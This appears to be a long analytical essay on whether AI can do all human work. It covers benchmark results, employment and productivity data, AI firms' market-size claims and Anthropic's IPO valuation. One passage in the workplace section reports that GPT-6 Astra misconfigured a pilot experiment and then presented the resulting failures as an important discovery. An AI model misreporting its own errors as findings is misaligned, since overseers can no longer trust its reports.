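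The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the whole amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 divided by 0.158), compared with the freelancers' average price of about $600. The true cost was lower because most attempts stayed within the limit. But a client would also have to review roughly six deliveries to find a good one, which takes skill.

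AI can't yet replace the human judges who inspect these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched the human judges on older models, but it was more lenient than they were on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% and the humans passed 8.33%. To notice the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and AI is still clumsy with professional software. AI may be improving quickly at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that its new system completes tasks on a test of computer use 1.9 times as fast as the previous one, though speed is only part of the problem.

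The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on applying the time horizon outside software. METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which is true of software, but AI was no less likely to succeed at the longer freelance projects in the Index. A trained musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which is still too hard for AI, while AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take an artist hours. So a 12-hour horizon in programming doesn't show which jobs of that length AI could do in other fields.

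The contrast with GDPval was sharpest in autumn 2025, when the leading model matched or beat professionals in 47% of GDPval comparisons and no agent completed more than 2.5% of the freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes much of the difference to the instructions, which are detailed in GDPval and often vague in freelance work. The products also differ. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a language model can more or less write out, while many freelance projects end in an animation, sound file or 3D model, which the AI has to use several programs to make. A model can therefore do very well on one test and very badly on the other even if both tests are sound.

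### A whole workplace

Freelance projects have a clear end, while employees' work also requires knowing how their organisation likes things done and what to do without being told. Epoch AI has tried to test this with five kinds of work that its staff do regularly, from graphic design to planning research. It marks the AI against the same list of requirements as a person.

In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the task requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A human researcher would probably have caught this mistake before writing the report, and one who didn't would need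 a supervisor to check the rest of their work.

A score of 65% can make AI look closer to taking over the job than it is, because easy requirements count as much as hard ones. But the test is also biased the other way. Epoch AI dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. If testers remove the tasks that AI can do reliably, its score can stay low while it takes over more of the job.

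Epoch AI is also one small organisation whose staff work at computers and know AI well. Few employers are better placed to hand their work to machines, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence of AI's current limits. A school or a building firm would presumably find it harder.

### Physical work

All these tests leave out physical work. Factories have used robots for decades, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024. Most of them repeat a few movements at a fixed station, while a plumber's work changes with every house.

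Driving is the physical job that machines have come closest to doing entirely. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run" (The Irish Times, *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse*, 2026). Roads suit machines unusually well because they have markings, rules and detailed maps, but the industry still needed well over a decade to get this far.

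Homes have none of these advantages. Last month Erdil forecast that robots would fold laundry at about human speed by 2027, which implies that he didn't think they could do so yet. No equivalent of the Remote Labor Index is in wide use for robots, so nobody can say what percentage of plumbing or nursing work they can do. Developers post videos of robots doing chores, but a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts it took or whether someone was steering the robot by remote control.

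### The share of work the tests sample

The Remote Labor Index contains about as many hours of work as one person does in three years, so no test directly covers much of the work people do. It is more useful to ask how much human work resembles the work in the tests.

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the others take nearly all their tasks from these jobs. But they use the parts that start with written instructions and end with a file, and leave out most meetings, negotiations and decisions about what to do next. If those parts make up a third to a half of the work, which is a guess, the tests represent 12% to 19% of American work. The worldwide share must be smaller, because a much larger part of the world's workforce farms, builds, or sells things in person.

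An AI with perfect scores on every test would therefore have shown that it can do perhaps a sixth of the work in a rich country. It might be able to do much of the rest, since a person who writes good legal briefs can often run a meeting too. But this kind of inference has failed for AI before. Many people would have expected a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to lay out a clear chart.

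### Productivity and employment

If AI were already doing a large part of human work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is faster than the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but about the same as the average since 1947.

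Generative AI reached nearly 53% of people within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report estimates that by early 2026 it was worth $172 billion a year to American users, beyond what they paid. Most of this value doesn't count as economic output, because nothing is bought when, for example, a family plans its holiday with a free chatbot. Even if all of it counted, it would add only about half a percent to the size of the US economy.

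Studies of employment find effects in some places and not in others. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had kept their jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records, found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. The findings are compatible if firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners but keep their existing staff. Both datasets end before the models of 2026 came out.

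More recent figures come from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers through nearly 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to care less about expertise when they can get a passable version from a chatbot.

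Some work has grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies would like this to be true, but one would also expect it if clients now do the small jobs themselves and hire people for the complicated ones.

### Slow adoption or limited ability

These modest effects could mean that AI can do a great deal and few firms use it properly, or that firms use it widely and it can't do much. As a rough approximation, the gain in productivity is the share of work AI could do, times the share of that work for which firms use it, times the saving when they do. Very different economies can arrive at the same figure:

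| | Slow adoption | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI could do | 40% | 5% |
| Share of that work for which firms use it | 10% | 80% |
| Saving where they use it | 25% | 25% |
| Gain in productivity | 1% | 1% |

The numbers are invented. In the first column's economy, productivity could rise by another 9% without better AI. In the second, firms already use most of what current AI can do and have to wait for new models to gain much more.

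The timing of gains would help show whether slow adoption or AI's limited ability is holding them back. If firms are slow to adopt AI, they should keep getting more out of the same model for years as they reorganise around it. If ability is the limit, gains should come soon after each new release, and mostly to firms that already use AI. New companies have no old departments to protect, so if AI could do whole jobs, some of them should also be growing large with hardly any staff and undercutting older competitors.

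Freelance markets are also useful evidence, because clients can switch to AI in an afternoon without dismissing anyone. In March 2026, when the UCLA data end, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. A 7% fall in demand is much closer to what we would expect if AI's ability were limited than if AI could do most projects and clients hadn't noticed.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's trials are even stronger evidence because adoption plays no part in them. Testers give the AI the work, files and software, and it usually fails. Ability therefore seems to be the main limit for whole projects and jobs at present. Adoption may matter more for small tasks. For example, Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, yet Epoch AI, which studies AI, has only partly automated that step.

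## How "all human work" becomes a market size

In 2025 SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion. The following spring, the company told prospective shareholders that the market for AI was worth $26.5 trillion, more than 8,000 times as much. That figure is most of SpaceX's total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Start-ups have long put TAMs in their pitches to venture capital funds. Companies going public also use them to argue for share prices far higher than their current sales would justify.

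### From software budgets to wages

The usual way to calculate a total addressable market (TAM) is to multiply the number of possible customers by what each might pay in a year. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX does this for home internet, multiplying 1.8 billion households by an average of $31 a month to get about $660 billion a year. It adds $200 billion for business broadband and $5 billion for governments, for a total of roughly $870 billion. Anyone can look up the numbers and check the calculation, though no company will ever connect every home on Earth.

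An AI company's total addressable market (TAM) depends on whether it counts what customers spend on software or what they spend on workers. Suppose a country has a million bookkeepers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year, and employers spend another $1,000 a year per bookkeeper on software. If the company treats its product as software, its TAM is $1 billion. If it treats the same product, sold to the same customers, as a replacement for bookkeepers, its TAM is $50 billion.

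The wage figure is much further from anything the seller could collect. Its actual revenue R would be

R = W × a × u × k × s

where W is the wage bill, a is the share of the work AI can do, u is the share of that work employers hand over, k is the price of the AI as a fraction of the wages it replaces, and s is the seller's share of sales. Say AI can do 60% of bookkeeping, employers use it for half of that, competition brings the price down to a fifth of the wages saved, and the seller wins a third of the business. Its revenue is then $1 billion, or 2% of the wage bill. That is still as much as all the bookkeeping software in the country used to bring in, so AI companies have a good reason to look at wages. But a TAM based on wages treats u, k and s as if they were all 1, and the boldest versions do the same with a.

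People easily overlook k. An employer who paid an AI company the full wages of the staff its AI replaced would save nothing. If several companies sell similar AI, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. Together, k and s largely determine value capture, the share of a technology's economic benefit that its seller keeps. In Restrepo's model, cheap computing limits what workers can earn, and for the same reason it limits what anyone can charge for the work. If AI could do a bookkeeper's whole job for $500 a year, the $50 billion would only be what bookkeeping used to cost.

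Lower prices can also increase demand. If legal advice cost a tenth as much, people might buy ten times as much of it, and total spending would stay the same. This seems quite likely for law and programming, but it is harder to imagine for bookkeeping, since most firms need only one set of accounts.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at up to $28.5 trillion. In its prospectus, published on 20 May, SpaceX called this "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". Fortune (2026) quoted that line and the breakdown of the market. The amended prospectus of 3 June gives the same figures.

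| Part of the market | Yearly revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Space services and equipment | $370 billion | 1% |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 3% |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 3% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Enterprise applications of AI | $22.7 trillion | 80% |

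SpaceX's estimate excludes China and Russia, as well as several markets that barely exist or don't exist yet, such as space tourism, asteroid mining and factories on Mars. Rockets and satellite internet, which brought in most of the company's revenue in 2025, account for only about 7% of the total.

Some of the markets included in the total compete with each other. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate. This rent counts as AI infrastructure revenue. If SpaceX won all of Anthropic's customers for AI applications, Anthropic would have no reason to keep renting. SpaceX therefore can't earn the maximum from both selling applications and renting computers to rivals that sell them, although adding the two figures together implies that it can.

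SpaceX warns readers that its estimates of future markets "may prove to be inaccurate" and that they should not place "undue reliance" on them. Almost every prospectus includes such warnings, so they don't show that SpaceX privately doubts its figure. But the warnings are accurate, particularly about the $22.7 trillion estimate for enterprise applications.

### Where the largest part may come from

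"Enterprise applications" usually means the software businesses use to run themselves, such as payroll and customer records. Market researchers expect this software to bring in $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion worldwide in 2030, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a newsletter article that tries to reconstruct each part of SpaceX's estimate. SpaceX's figure for enterprise applications is 16 to 20 times as large.

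The newsletter traces the $22.7 trillion to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and four other countries founded in 2020. If that is right, the figure is an estimate of the world's digital economy, which the organisation defines as all activity "reliant on, significantly enhanced, or enabled by digital technologies". That would include Walmart's online sales, Netflix subscriptions and card payments. It would also include telecommunications and online advertising, which SpaceX counts separately, so SpaceX would be counting some of the money twice.

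SpaceX names the organisation's report, *Digital Economy Trends 2026*, in a list of 41 sources, but the list doesn't match sources to figures. SpaceX also says its estimates exclude China and Russia, while Cape Fear Advisors describes the $22.7 trillion as a worldwide total. Either SpaceX mistakenly included the two countries in its largest figure, or the figure isn't quite what the newsletter says it is.

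The newsletter's other reconstructions are also a reason for caution. For broadband, it multiplies 1.75 billion households by $42 a month and gets $882 billion, which it takes as confirmation of its method. SpaceX actually used $31 a month and counted business customers for the rest. The newsletter reached nearly the same total by a different calculation, which is easy to do when one of the inputs is a guess. Its explanation of the $22.7 trillion is plausible, since nothing in the conventional software market comes near that amount, but the matching total doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

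Cape Fear Advisors also complains that SpaceX gives no year for its TAM. SpaceX gives none for the total, but it does date some of the parts. The $370 billion for space is the size of that market in 2025, and the counts of households and mobile devices are also from 2025. But SpaceX calls its $26.5 trillion AI market "projected", so it seems to have added today's market for satellites and internet access to a future market for AI.

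The missing year matters because prices change. In the newsletter's reconstruction, the $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure combines the demand for computing expected in 2030 with the 2025 price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip, $3.33 an hour. Early in 2023, the same chip rented for about $8 an hour. If the price fell to $1.75 by 2030, as the newsletter says it could, the market would be about half as large with the same number of chips in use.

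If the newsletter is right about the $22.7 trillion, SpaceX counted the business of every company that depends on digital technology instead of counting wages, as though an AI supplier could collect all of that business. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX describes AI as something that makes people more capable rather than a substitute for human minds. That is very different from Musk's prediction that all jobs will be optional.

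### Anthropic's $30 trillion

Anthropic's figure is closer to a count of human work. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors its TAM was more than $30 trillion. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) relays the Journal's explanation that Anthropic started from all the work AI models could do, rather than from an existing category such as business software or cloud computing. Alex Brunicki, of the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that for a product that does a job from start to finish, the TAM is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

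Whether Anthropic went on to use the $30 trillion figure is unconfirmed. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, wrote only that Anthropic was "likely" to give it to investors, and the company didn't publish its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) until 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the prospectus, and a market size isn't among them. This is weak evidence that the figure is missing, because Mowshowitz was mainly interested in safety, finances and who controls the company. For now, the figure is best treated as the Journal's account of a planned pitch, whereas SpaceX's figure appears in its public prospectus.

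To reach $30 trillion from wages alone, Anthropic would need to count every desk job in the world and a good deal of physical work too. World output is between $111 trillion and $120 trillion a year, depending on the estimate, and workers receive about half of it. Dingel and Neiman found that the 37% of US jobs people could do from home paid 46% of all US wages. If jobs like these earned the same share of wages worldwide, they would pay roughly $26 trillion to $28 trillion. The real amount must be lower, since poorer countries have more farm workers and fewer lawyers. Anthropic may have included something other than wages, but the reports don't explain the sum in enough detail to tell.

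A TAM of this kind is therefore a capability forecast expressed in money. It assumes AI will be able to do most office work, and probably more, but gives no date or probability. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's trials suggest that AI can't do this yet.

### Whether anyone takes the figures literally

Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called SpaceX's TAM "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math*. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's "nonsense" and pointed out that the American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Hickey's comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic sells to customers in many countries. Gross domestic product also leaves out what firms buy from each other and use up in production. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, sales come to $4 but GDP rises by only $3. Total world sales are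 much larger than world GDP, so a $30 trillion market is arithmetically possible. A single company with revenue equal to a quarter of world GDP is less plausible.

A TAM is usually defended as a ceiling rather than a forecast. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's as a kind of mission statement and to build their own models from the company's contracts, current markets and upcoming products. Nolan reports that Anthropic hopes for annual sales of close to $200 billion by the end of the decade, about three times the rate it had reached in July. That would be less than 1% of its reported TAM.

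This is a reasonable description of how professionals work, but a ceiling is informative only when a company might hit it. A TAM would show, for example, that a bakery can't expect to sell 2,000 loaves a day in a village of 500 people. Anthropic's plan for 2030 would look just as achievable if its TAM were $3 trillion, so the other $27 trillion can't help a professional judge the plan. Brunicki also thinks small investors are more likely to take the number at face value. If both observations are right, the figure has the most influence on the people least able to check it, and works mainly as a valuation narrative.

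TAMs can also be too low. When Amazon went public in 1997, it wrote about the worldwide market for books, then worth $90 billion a year. Its annual revenue is now several times that, because it went on to sell nearly everything else. An investor who had treated the book market as a limit would have missed one of the best investments of the period. But Amazon did not succeed by winning all of its original market, and its low estimate doesn't make another company's high estimate more likely to be right.

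### Uber's $6 trillion

In its 2019 prospectus, Uber put the market for personal transport at $5.7 trillion. The journalist Robert Cyran described this as "essentially all journeys made in 175 countries, including public transit", according to Axios. Most of those journeys were by people driving their own cars, who weren't paying anybody to drive them. Uber counted what households already spent on travel as a market, much as AI companies do with the wages employers pay.

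Uber sold its shares at $45 each in May 2019 and lost $8.5 billion that year. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023. In 2024 customers spent about $83 billion on rides, most of which went to the drivers. That spending was 1.5% of the $5.7 trillion. The shares ended 2024 at about $60, up a third in five and a half years, while the main index of large American companies roughly doubled.

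Uber became a large and profitable business while winning almost none of its claimed total addressable market (TAM). The TAM was useless for predicting revenue, and the right question for investors was whether Uber could make money from a small share of journeys. WeWork, which rented out office space, claimed a market of $1.6 trillion in 2019, the same year Uber made its claim. It withdrew its share sale within weeks and went bankrupt in 2023. Investors could not have used the claimed market sizes to predict which company would succeed.

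AI could capture a larger share of its total addressable market (TAM) than Uber has. Most people kept their cars because a ride with a paid driver usually costs more than driving themselves. AI costs much less than a person for the work it can do well, so employers have a stronger reason to switch. But that low cost also reduces what AI companies can charge.

### When every company expects to win

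SpaceX and Anthropic count much of the same work in their total addressable markets. The overlap is reasonable in itself, since two bakeries in one town also have the same possible customers. But investors make a mistake if they value both companies as if each will win most of the sales.

The finance professors Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran call this the "big market delusion", in a 2020 paper of that name. In their account, the market is big or soon will be. Its size attracts confident founders, and funds that prefer to back them. Each company has a plausible plan to win a large share, and each investor studies one plan at a time, with competitors listed only as a risk near the end. Share prices then rise across the industry, although the companies are rivals and can't all succeed. Cornell and Damodaran apply the idea to the internet companies of the 1990s, online advertising and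 cannabis.

Suppose the market for AI will be worth $2 trillion a year in 2035, and five companies compete for it. Investors in each company pay a price that makes sense if it wins 30% of the market, or $600 billion a year. Any one of the five could do this, but all five together would need $3 trillion a year. Investors have therefore paid for at least $1 trillion a year in revenue that the companies won't earn, even if no one can tell in advance which of them will fall short.

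Investors can have large hopes for all five companies without overpaying. If each had a one-in-five chance of taking the whole market, four would fail completely, but each company's expected share would be 20%, and the five expected shares would add up to 100%. An investor who paid for 20% of the market in each company would have made no error. The delusion would be paying for 30% in each, because those shares add up to 150% of the market.

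Competition is a further problem, because the $2 trillion depends on the price of AI. Five companies with similar models will cut prices to win customers from each other, and free models that anyone can download push prices down further. Brunicki told Nolan that cheaper specialised models built on open-source systems could make it hard for Anthropic to keep a large share. At those lower prices, the market may be worth $1 trillion, even if AI does all the work the companies predicted.

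In October 1999, the 199 internet companies that analyst Mary Meeker tracked had a combined value of $450 billion, sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion. Their investors were right that people would soon shop, read the news and find partners online, but the Nasdaq still lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Brunicki thinks today's AI companies are sounder, since many already have substantial revenue, and expects the winners to be larger than any previous companies. He also expects many of those now raising money at valuations in the billions to "go to zero".

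## What share prices say about belief in the claim

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as US share indexes fell to seven-month lows over worries about AI. The company had set the price at $83, above its announced range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It sold 980 million shares and raised about $81 billion, the most in any IPO so far. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, valuing Anthropic at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a total of $1.3 trillion at the same closing price. The two closing totals imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, and the larger count probably includes shares that staff and others have a right to but don't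 yet own.

The buyers may agree with Amodei that AI will become better than people at essentially everything, or they may only expect Anthropic to sell a lot of software. Calculating the sales that would justify the price is one way to tell how much they need to believe.

### From price to revenue

Damodaran (2026), in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, did this in August, when the rumoured price for Anthropic was $2 trillion. He assumed that investors want 10% a year, that the AI market matures in ten years, and that Anthropic then keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax. He gives only the answer, but the steps are easy to reconstruct.

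1. Investors who pay $2 trillion and want 10% a year need the company to be worth $5.19 trillion after ten years (2 × 1.1¹⁰), if it pays no dividends and issues no new shares.
2. A mature company sells for some multiple of its yearly profit. Damodaran's answer implies a multiple of about 14.4, so Anthropic would need a profit of $360 billion a year.
3. At a 30% margin, a profit of $360 billion takes revenue of $1.2 trillion.

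As a formula, the revenue needed is

R = P × (1 + r)ᵀ / (m × q)

where P is today's price, r the yearly return investors want, T the number of years, m the profit margin and q the multiple at the end. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Damodaran's, with a price of $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| The same, but the market takes 15 years to mature | $1.9 trillion |
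| The same, but a margin of 20% | $1.8 trillion |
| The same, but a final multiple of 25 | $0.7 trillion |
| The same, but the first day's closing value of $1.75 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| The same, but the offering value of $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

No company has yet had annual revenue of $1 trillion, but $1.2 trillion is only 4% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly calculated from all the labour AI could do. Suppose AI could do half of that labour, employers used it for half of what it could do, AI cost a third of the wages it replaced, and Anthropic made half of all sales. Anthropic's revenue would be $1.25 trillion, although people still did three quarters of the work.

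Full automation wouldn't guarantee that revenue either. If AI did all the work that earns $30 trillion in wages, but competition pushed its price down to a tenth of those wages and Anthropic made 30% of the sales, the company would take in $0.9 trillion. For someone deciding whether to pay $2 trillion, prices and competitors therefore matter at least as much as what AI will be able to do.

Damodaran is one investor who can justify a high valuation without the claim. He called a $22 trillion estimate of xAI's market "more hallucination than estimate", and in June he said on a podcast, transcribed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, that he would accept a market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion for AI. Yet in October he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the offering value. Zhitong Finance, a Chinese news service, reports that he expected revenue of about $1 trillion by 2036,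 with $1.5 trillion in the best case and $200 billion in the worst.

He finds it harder to justify the prices of all AI companies together. In August he put their combined value at $5 trillion, which he considered a low estimate, and assumed an average margin of 20%. On those figures, they would need $5 trillion a year in revenue within ten years, nearly the whole market he was willing to accept. He also valued SpaceX at only $1.3 trillion when it was trading at $2.7 trillion. Some of the people who paid that price may well have believed in something closer to full automation.

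### Sales so far and sales planned

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67 billion. Annual revenue would have to grow 18-fold to reach $1.2 trillion, which would take ten years at about 33% a year.

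That would be a sharp slowdown from its recent growth, but very few companies have grown so fast for so long from such a size. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) gives some reasons why growth had already slowed by the third quarter: OpenAI was winning customers, Anthropic was short of computing power, and some firms had switched to cheaper open-source models. Anthropic's five largest customers also provide a quarter of its revenue, so losing one would noticeably reduce that revenue.

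Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach nearly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which would require growth of only about 32% a year from the third quarter's rate. If Amodei is right that AI could be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, $200 billion looks very low. That figure would make sense if employers were slow to use such AI, competition made it extremely cheap, or other developers won most of the customers. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's financial planners expect a very useful product that still leaves most work to people.

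The leaders of the other two companies talk about larger sums. Damodaran recalls Musk suggesting that SpaceX could have revenue of $1 trillion in 2030, roughly forty times its current revenue. Damodaran thinks this could happen only if AI takes off and xAI's Grok is among the winners. Even $1 trillion would be less than 4% of the market SpaceX described to investors. Altman spoke in July of "trillions" in revenue for OpenAI but gave no year. OpenAI had revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and in March was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026).

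Someone who believes the developers could reply that companies show investors only figures that investors will accept. A finance chief would lose credibility by forecasting $5 trillion for 2030, but has a good chance of beating a forecast of $200 billion. The objection is reasonable, because projections are partly meant to sell shares, and a cautious one can do that too.

Anthropic's contracts are harder to dismiss, since it has to pay for them whatever its investors think. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that by November it had committed to spending nearly $901 billion on infrastructure. Spread evenly over eight years, which is a guess, that is about $113 billion a year. Damodaran reports that computing costs had fallen to 48% of its quarterly revenue. At that ratio, spending $113 billion a year on computing would imply annual revenue of about $235 billion,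 which is close to the projection. Anthropic may want far more computing than suppliers and lenders will give it, so the contracts don't prove what its leaders privately expect. But they suggest that it expects to become one of the largest companies in the world, and they don't require it to replace most of the workforce.

### How far apart the valuations are

The research firm New Constructs also worked backwards from a price of $2 trillion, and its analyst Kyle Guske called the offering an "unprecedented test" of investors' gullibility. *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the firm's three scenarios, all of which assume that revenue doubles in 2027.

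| Yearly growth, 2028 to 2035 | Operating margin | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 10% | $2 trillion |
| 36% | 20% | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% | 20% | $144 billion |

The bottom row is the lowest valuation with a published model, but it doesn't assume that AI fails. It assumes that Anthropic's revenue doubles in 2027 and then grows 20% a year for eight years, to more than eight times its 2026 level. The valuation is low partly because New Constructs subtracts $518 billion for planned spending on cloud services and data centres. Without that subtraction, it would be $662 billion. If the assumed margin already covers the cost of this computing, New Constructs has counted that cost twice.

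Even next year's sales are very uncertain. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that revenue in 2027 will be about $82 billion if the slowdown continues and at least $193 billion if any of the eight earlier growth rates it measured returns. It then assumes that Anthropic grows as fast as Google's parent company did in its best decade. On that assumption, someone who paid $2 trillion for the company would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year starting from the lower revenue, which is less than a US government bond pays, and 11.4% to 13.9% starting from the higher.

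In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) values the company at under $1 billion and offers no model for that figure. His serious point is that the inputs to valuation models usually matter far more than the mathematics. This is true of Anthropic, and it limits what anyone can learn from the company's share price. One investor can pay $97 a share because they expect high margins on modest sales, while another pays the same price because they expect AI to do everyone's job for very little money.

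### The interest-rate test

Share prices reflect beliefs about particular companies as well as beliefs about AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look instead at real interest rates, what lenders earn after inflation. They argue that if people expected AI to transform the economy soon, these rates would already be high.

People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years have little reason to save for that time, and good reason to borrow and enjoy some of the money now. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Rates would also rise if people feared that AI would kill everyone, because nobody needs savings after that. A simple textbook version of the relationship is

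r = ρ + h + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ describes how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, h is zero and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five points.

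In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Basil Halperin says that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. The US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about −1% then, so they should now yield roughly 2% to 3%. Halperin attributes part of the rise to technology companies' enormous spending on data centres. The end of the pandemic-era policies that had held rates down must also explain much of it. If investors were sure of the 10% growth that some AI leaders talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

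Chow and colleagues first made the argument when interest rates were lower, and they saw two possible explanations for the low rates. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly underestimating its likelihood.

Investors could also give explosive growth a modest probability. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 10% a year, starting now, would raise the ten-year rate by only about 0.6 points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 3.2 points. Today's rates are therefore hard to reconcile with confidence in explosive growth, but they are consistent with investors seeing a small chance of it. They are even weaker evidence about the full-automation claim, because the value of a ten-year bond hardly depends on whether machines can do all human work in 2060.

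A more basic objection is that AI might push real rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi first studied US bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means investors lowered their growth expectations, and Halperin takes it as a sign that "the market on average has been disappointed" by the new models.

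The July 2026 version of the study makes disappointment a less likely explanation. Andrews and Farboodi now cover 30 releases from four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025, and use a crowdsourced forecast to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. Yields fell mostly around the releases that were good news. Investors seem to have reacted to better AI by buying more government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

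People who fear for their jobs might save more. The asset manager PIMCO argues that AI could lower interest rates for years by making people save as a precaution and by improving governments' finances, even if it also speeds up growth. In an economic model in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

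If the prospect of AGI can push interest rates up or down, low rates are weak evidence that investors dismiss AGI. But real rates of 10% with no other obvious cause would suggest that investors expected something extraordinary.

Under both theories, investors who came to expect explosive growth would demand a much higher return on shares, either because safe loans paid more or because shares seemed riskier. If they demanded 18% a year instead of 10%, Anthropic would need revenue of $2.4 trillion in ten years to justify a price of $2 trillion, assuming the same final multiple. Belief in the claim could therefore lower an AI company's share price if its expected sales stayed the same.

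### What price moves can show

In September, Huang said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%, and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. That would explain why companies that depend on OpenAI gained and others didn't. Investors seem to have learned something about who was ahead, and they didn't need an opinion on whether Astra was AGI to do so.

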